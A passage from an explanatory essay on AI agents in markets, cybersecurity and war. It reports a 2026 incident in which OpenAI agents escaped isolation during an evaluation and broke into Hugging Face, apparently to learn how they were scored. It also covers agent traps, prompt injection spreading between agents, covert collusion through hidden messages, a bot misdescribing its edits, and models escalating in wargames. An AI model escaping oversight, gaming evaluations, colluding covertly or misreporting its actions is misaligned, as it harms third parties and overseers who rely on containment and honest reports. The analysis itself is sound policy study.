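A language model reduces both costs to a few cents. Both applicants now send the tailored letter, and the employer cannot tell them apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined whether this happened on Freelancer.com, a site for hiring freelancers. They compared applications sent before and after the release of ChatGPT, using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored how closely a sample of the application letters matched the job advertisements.

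Before ChatGPT, a letter that was better tailored to the job by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. Applicants who wrote better-tailored letters had also spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job. After ChatGPT, employers placed much less value on tailoring, and a well-tailored letter no longer predicted that the applicant would finish the job. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had tended to take less effort.

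Employers also had more to read. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the average letter grew from 89 words to 111. The letters for one job therefore grew from about 2,600 words in total to 6,900, for work that usually paid around $110. AI may not account for all of the increase, but the increase gives employers a strong reason to have a program read the letters.

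The employers in this study were people, and the site ranked applicants mainly by reputation without looking at their letters, so the study did not observe automated screening. However, the researchers' scoring program did roughly what a screening program would do, and its scores stopped identifying the people who would finish the job. An employer using similar software would probably have had the same problem.

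Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the letters' value as a signal to see who lost. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers could see little except price and reputation. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, and workers as a group lost about 4 per cent of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages more than made up for worse hires.

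The simulation isolates one effect of language models and leaves out the possibility that they also made weak programmers better at the work. Cover letters may matter less for permanent jobs, because employers can interview applicants or set a test. But interviews and tests take the employer's time, and applicants may also use AI to pass a test.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

Security programs can compete to find a flaw before somebody exploits it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage automatic defences. Teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) examines the code and results of all seven finalists.

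Once the final began, the teams could no longer touch their systems. Each had up to $135,000 to spend on language models and computing. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the seven systems had together found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, far less than many companies pay a security specialist for a day.

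The results of the newer DARPA challenge are weaker evidence about a contest between attackers and defenders. No opponent tried to exploit the flaws in its final, so it did not test whether the patches would have arrived in time. An earlier DARPA competition, which ended in 2016, made programs attack one another's software while defending their own, but it used simplified software built for the event. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the newer challenge's winning team, contrasts that software with the real projects the team's system had to repair.

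The systems failed to repair eleven of the planted flaws they found. A defender would have to deal with all eleven, because an attacker with equally good tools would need only one. But the defender has the advantage of being able to search software before releasing it.

The organisers also had to examine submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes an automatic repair system. A patch can stop a crash and still break something the program's users need. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software would have to do the same checking, and the $152 figure does not include their time.

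### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began to communicate during a security evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, though it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

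Both sides used AI in this real-world incident. Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation, detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it did so largely with its own AI. It published that notice on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and says that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day that the attack had come from OpenAI's agents, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

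Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and the evaluation continued after an alert on 27 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. Better detection would not have been enough unless someone also stopped the agents after an alert.

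The intruders reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and several of its services' credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered the public models and data its users download. Its staff still had to investigate the intrusion, which resulted from another company's test of its own agents, and check whether any customers' data had been exposed.

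## Whether the older contests are a good guide to AI agents

Warnings about AI agents often begin with high-frequency trading, the best-documented case of programs competing too fast for people to follow. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect bargaining to become a similar contest between programs, which they call high-frequency negotiation. If one traveller's agent gets a cheaper room by haggling with fifty hotels at once, other travellers will want agents that do the same, and the hotels will need agents to answer them.

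The older contests are only a partial guide to AI agents. Traders racing to use an outdated share price compete for a fixed gain, but negotiation can increase the total gain. Suppose two families want the same holiday flat. One would pay $60 more for it than for the flat next door, and the other only $10 more. If the second family's agent gives up the flat for $30, the first family is $30 better off and the second $20. Agents that bargain faster could find many such deals. Once they have found them, further haggling only changes who gets more, and experiments suggest that people with weaker agents get less.

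### How trouble among agents could spread

Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another a sandbox economy. Its permeability is how easily events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. A test market with play money is barely permeable, while a market where agents spend from their users' bank accounts is highly permeable. A sealed market would be useless, because the agents could never buy anything a person wanted. The researchers expect a highly permeable agent economy to grow without anyone designing it, since no single company or government controls how permeable it is.

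Problems in fast markets have spread beyond them before. In May 2010, arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares, and stop-loss orders spread it to small investors. Anthropic's office market was much better contained. Each of its 69 participants had $100, so the agents could have lost at most $6,900 in cash.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents, which could set a similar limit on a larger scale if people could exchange only so much real money for it. But a limit on changing it back might make people rush to do so whenever the currency looked weak, as investors in China may have rushed to sell shares before the trading halts of January 2016.

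The researchers also want three levels of oversight. Programs would check every transaction and block those that broke simple rules. Other programs would freeze suspicious accounts and collect evidence, and people would judge only the hardest cases. Spam filtering already works roughly like this, and the proposal would share its main weakness, because people would never see a fraud that the first programs missed.

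In the haggling experiments, some buyers' agents gave away their budgets as soon as the seller asked. A narrower proposal would address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could then prove that it can afford a price without disclosing its budget.

### Runaway reactions

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a group of programs can become unstable even if each works well alone. Most of these problems have already appeared in the older contests or in simulations.

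| Pattern | What happens | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Each reaction causes the next | Two booksellers' programs raised their prices by about 27% a round |
| Cycle | The programs keep returning to earlier behaviour | A simulated spammer dropped and reused the same words as the filter adapted |
| Phase transition | A gradual change abruptly alters the whole system | Going from 100 to 200 DeepSeek agents in a simulated market raised the chance of a crash from 2% to 92% |
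| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | Hammond and colleagues knew of none in leading AI systems |

The researchers also ran a small experiment on clashing conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The Wikipedia bots that followed slightly different naming rules had a similar problem. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer agents could often avoid such a clash by talking to each other first, unless they have to react at once.

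Possible remedies include enforced pauses, staggered model updates, and limits or charges that reduce the number of agents active at once. Staggering the agents' decisions helped in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, but only up to a certain number of agents. A charge has to be high enough to deter agents, since the low fees on the Base blockchain did not stop bots from using up most of the new capacity.

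### Market rules as a form of alignment

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that this is not enough if the market rewards bad behaviour. It cites a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder, in which extremely simple simulated traders still produced sensible market outcomes because of the rules they traded under.

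Their method describes an exchange as a set of reactions. A matching buy order and sell order combine into a trade, a better offer blocks a worse one, and unmatched orders stay for the next step. Because the rules are explicit, a designer can try to prove, for example, that the exchange never leaves a buyer waiting at a price above a seller's offer. Proving that nobody will snipe outdated prices is harder because it depends on traders' choices, though the designer can change the rules to make sniping less profitable.

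Inverso and colleagues offer no experiments, but the London races support their argument. Firms raced there because a continuous market gave them an incentive to. Making the traders more honest would not have removed that incentive, though batch auctions probably would have. But Microsoft's simulated market is evidence against their argument, because agents there usually took the first offer even though no rule gave it priority.

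### The flash war argument

The most serious use of the trading comparison applies it to war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2016 he wrote *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2018 he warned of a "flash war" in *Foreign Policy*.

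The argument starts with an arms race in speed. Each military gains by reacting before its enemy does, so each may hand decisions to programs even if it would rather keep people in charge. Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a former US deputy defence secretary used to ask how the country would respond if a rival's machines made worse but faster decisions.

Enemies also keep their programs secret, so nobody can test in advance how the two sides' programs will react to each other. One side's drones might move to protect a ship, and the other side's might treat the movement as an attack and fire. The fighting could spread before either commander understood how it began. Financial exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but in war, as CNAS put it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and nobody can undo a missile strike.

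There is no documented flash war. In the closest cases Scharre describes, one side's equipment reported a missile that did not exist. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. Its operator accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the jet's crew. The army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April an operator readied a battery in response to a false missile alarm, apparently without realising that the system was set to fire automatically. It shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot.

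These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. A person in the loop did not prevent either shooting, but people stopped the system before it could repeat the mistake many times. Scharre fears a fleet that makes the same mistake everywhere at once, with nobody able to switch it off.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says that militaries should learn from the safeguards that financial regulators introduced after 2010. But those safeguards stop everyone at once. A military that pauses only its own weapons is like a trading firm that switches off alone, except that its enemy may keep shooting. A military circuit breaker would therefore need an agreement between enemies and a way for each to check that the other had stopped.

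### Objections, and what wargames add

One objection is that leaders won't give machines the decisions that matter most. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes this argument about nuclear weapons. A US law calls for keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions.

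The same article describes a danger in speed, though. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a reported nuclear attack and respond. New missiles that manoeuvre around sensors could leave them less than ten minutes. People would still decide, but they would have less time to discover that a warning was false. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a report of five American missiles, partly because an attack with so few made no sense to him. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

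Physical limits also slow a war down, because ships have to sail and armies need fuel. For this reason, according to a summary of Scharre's interview by Rodriguez, AI is expected to change cyberwarfare fastest. But a fast clash between computer programs could start a slower war. If an intrusion damaged a country's early-warning system, its leaders might think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike.

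Other critics think the literature is too one-sided. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) argues that common fears overlook how militaries use such systems in practice, as one part of a larger process for deciding on the use of force. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says most writers dwell on risks such as flash wars and neglect the bargaining advantages that AI could bring. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks will make leaders more cautious. That may happen, but in financial markets, trading firms kept racing after the 2010 crash, and exchanges and regulators had to add safeguards.

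Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that language models might be able to weigh the stakes and the context as Petrov did, but wargames give some reason for doubt. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and others in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. According to AI Frontiers, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises in a King's College London study reported in February 2026.

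These results are a good reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis. They are weaker evidence for a flash war, because they show what a model chooses when it plays the leader, not whether two sides' weapons can escalate faster than people can stop them. A model may also behave differently if it detects that the crisis is simulated.

### The case against fighting AI with AI

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks talk of speed has misled defenders. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, published in September 2026, he disputes security companies' claims that AI now lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

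Automatic attacks were already fast in 2003, when the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds and the worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. The most damaging attacks on companies are slower, because people usually do the difficult part by hand. After getting into one computer, they look for passwords that will let them take over the rest. The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another. That time had been falling since before ChatGPT existed, so Hutchins doubts that AI explains the trend.

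A faster detector may not help much. If a company needs 30 minutes to lock stolen accounts and disconnect infected computers, the average intruder gets away even if a program raises the alarm instantly. Hutchins would rather use three measures, none of which requires a language model: storing passwords where an intruder can't read them, stopping office computers from connecting to one another unnecessarily, and having ordinary software cut off a machine as soon as it shows clear signs of password theft.

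The older contests mostly support this advice. Closing a spammer's bank account did not require a better filter, and in the simulated stock market a simple freeze on orders worked without waiting for a model. But prevention cannot replace every detector. A mail provider still has to sort billions of messages, and Hugging Face credited its own AI with much of the work of detecting July's break-in.

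Hutchins is less convincing about what AI attackers can do. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network with no active defences in three of ten attempts. He puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough to hire several human attackers. But the success rate was still rising when the model reached its spending limit, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that did have defenders. His claim that criminals seldom use such agents may still be right, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own evaluation.

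### What makes language-model agents different

A language model's slowness should make it easier to supervise. Hutchins estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process an article as long as his. A person could interrupt one agent in that time, but not a large number. If a reviewer can read a negotiation in two minutes, checking a million a day would take more than 4,000 people working eight hours each. A slow agent can also write an ordinary program that runs at full speed. Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical models in which a few fast elements are enough to cause abrupt changes in a mostly slow system.

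AI agents also work across different fields, which makes them harder to supervise. A trading program sends orders to an exchange, which can reject them. An AI agent might read an email, sign in to a shop and move money in one afternoon, so the mail provider, the shop and the bank would each see only part of what it did. The company that runs the agent could keep a complete record of its actions, but outsiders would need access to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) predicts that agents will be able to exploit an unstable market, or even deliberately destabilise it, in more flexible ways than trading algorithms can.

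Text can steer an AI agent away from its task, whereas false orders can fool a trading program but can't make it send an email. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", web pages written to make a visiting agent spend money or reveal private information. Malicious instructions can also spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps required grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, one would become a million in 20 steps. Supervisors can also use text to control agents, as the Wikipedia editor did in silencing one for about a week.

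AI agents' ability to bargain and explain can help or harm. Mathbot and FrescoBot reversed each other's edits for two and a half years because neither could ask what the other was doing. Two AI agents might settle the dispute in a minute and leave a conversation that a person could read. They might also agree to raise prices, or hide messages in ordinary-looking text, a form of collusion that Hammond and colleagues discuss. United Nations University argues that in war a slightly slower system that people can interpret is much safer than a fast one they can't. But an explanation helps only if it is true, and CyberBot II described its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting parts of footnotes.

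Many agents run on the same few models, so their errors may coincide. Suppose n agents each make a mistake with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is ρ. The variance of the number of agents that are wrong at once is

n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 10,000 agents and a 1 per cent error rate, an average of 100 are wrong. If their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 10, so the number rarely goes far above 120. If ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315. Fewer than 100 agents may then fail on most days, but on a few days many hundreds fail together. Testing a single agent would show the same 1 per cent error rate in both cases.

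Hammond and colleagues argue that shared models and overlapping training data create this risk, but they do not measure it. Buying agents from different companies may not be enough to avoid it, since all three models that Wang and Saxena tested usually sold in response to the same unsourced report.

Sharing a model has one advantage for supervisors, because a flaw found in one agent can be corrected in all of them. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer could also stop every agent at once, which nobody can do with spam. The developer could not do this with models that people have downloaded. Stopping every agent could also cause damage if other people were relying on them, as sellers were relying on trading firms' programs when many firms switched them off in 2010.
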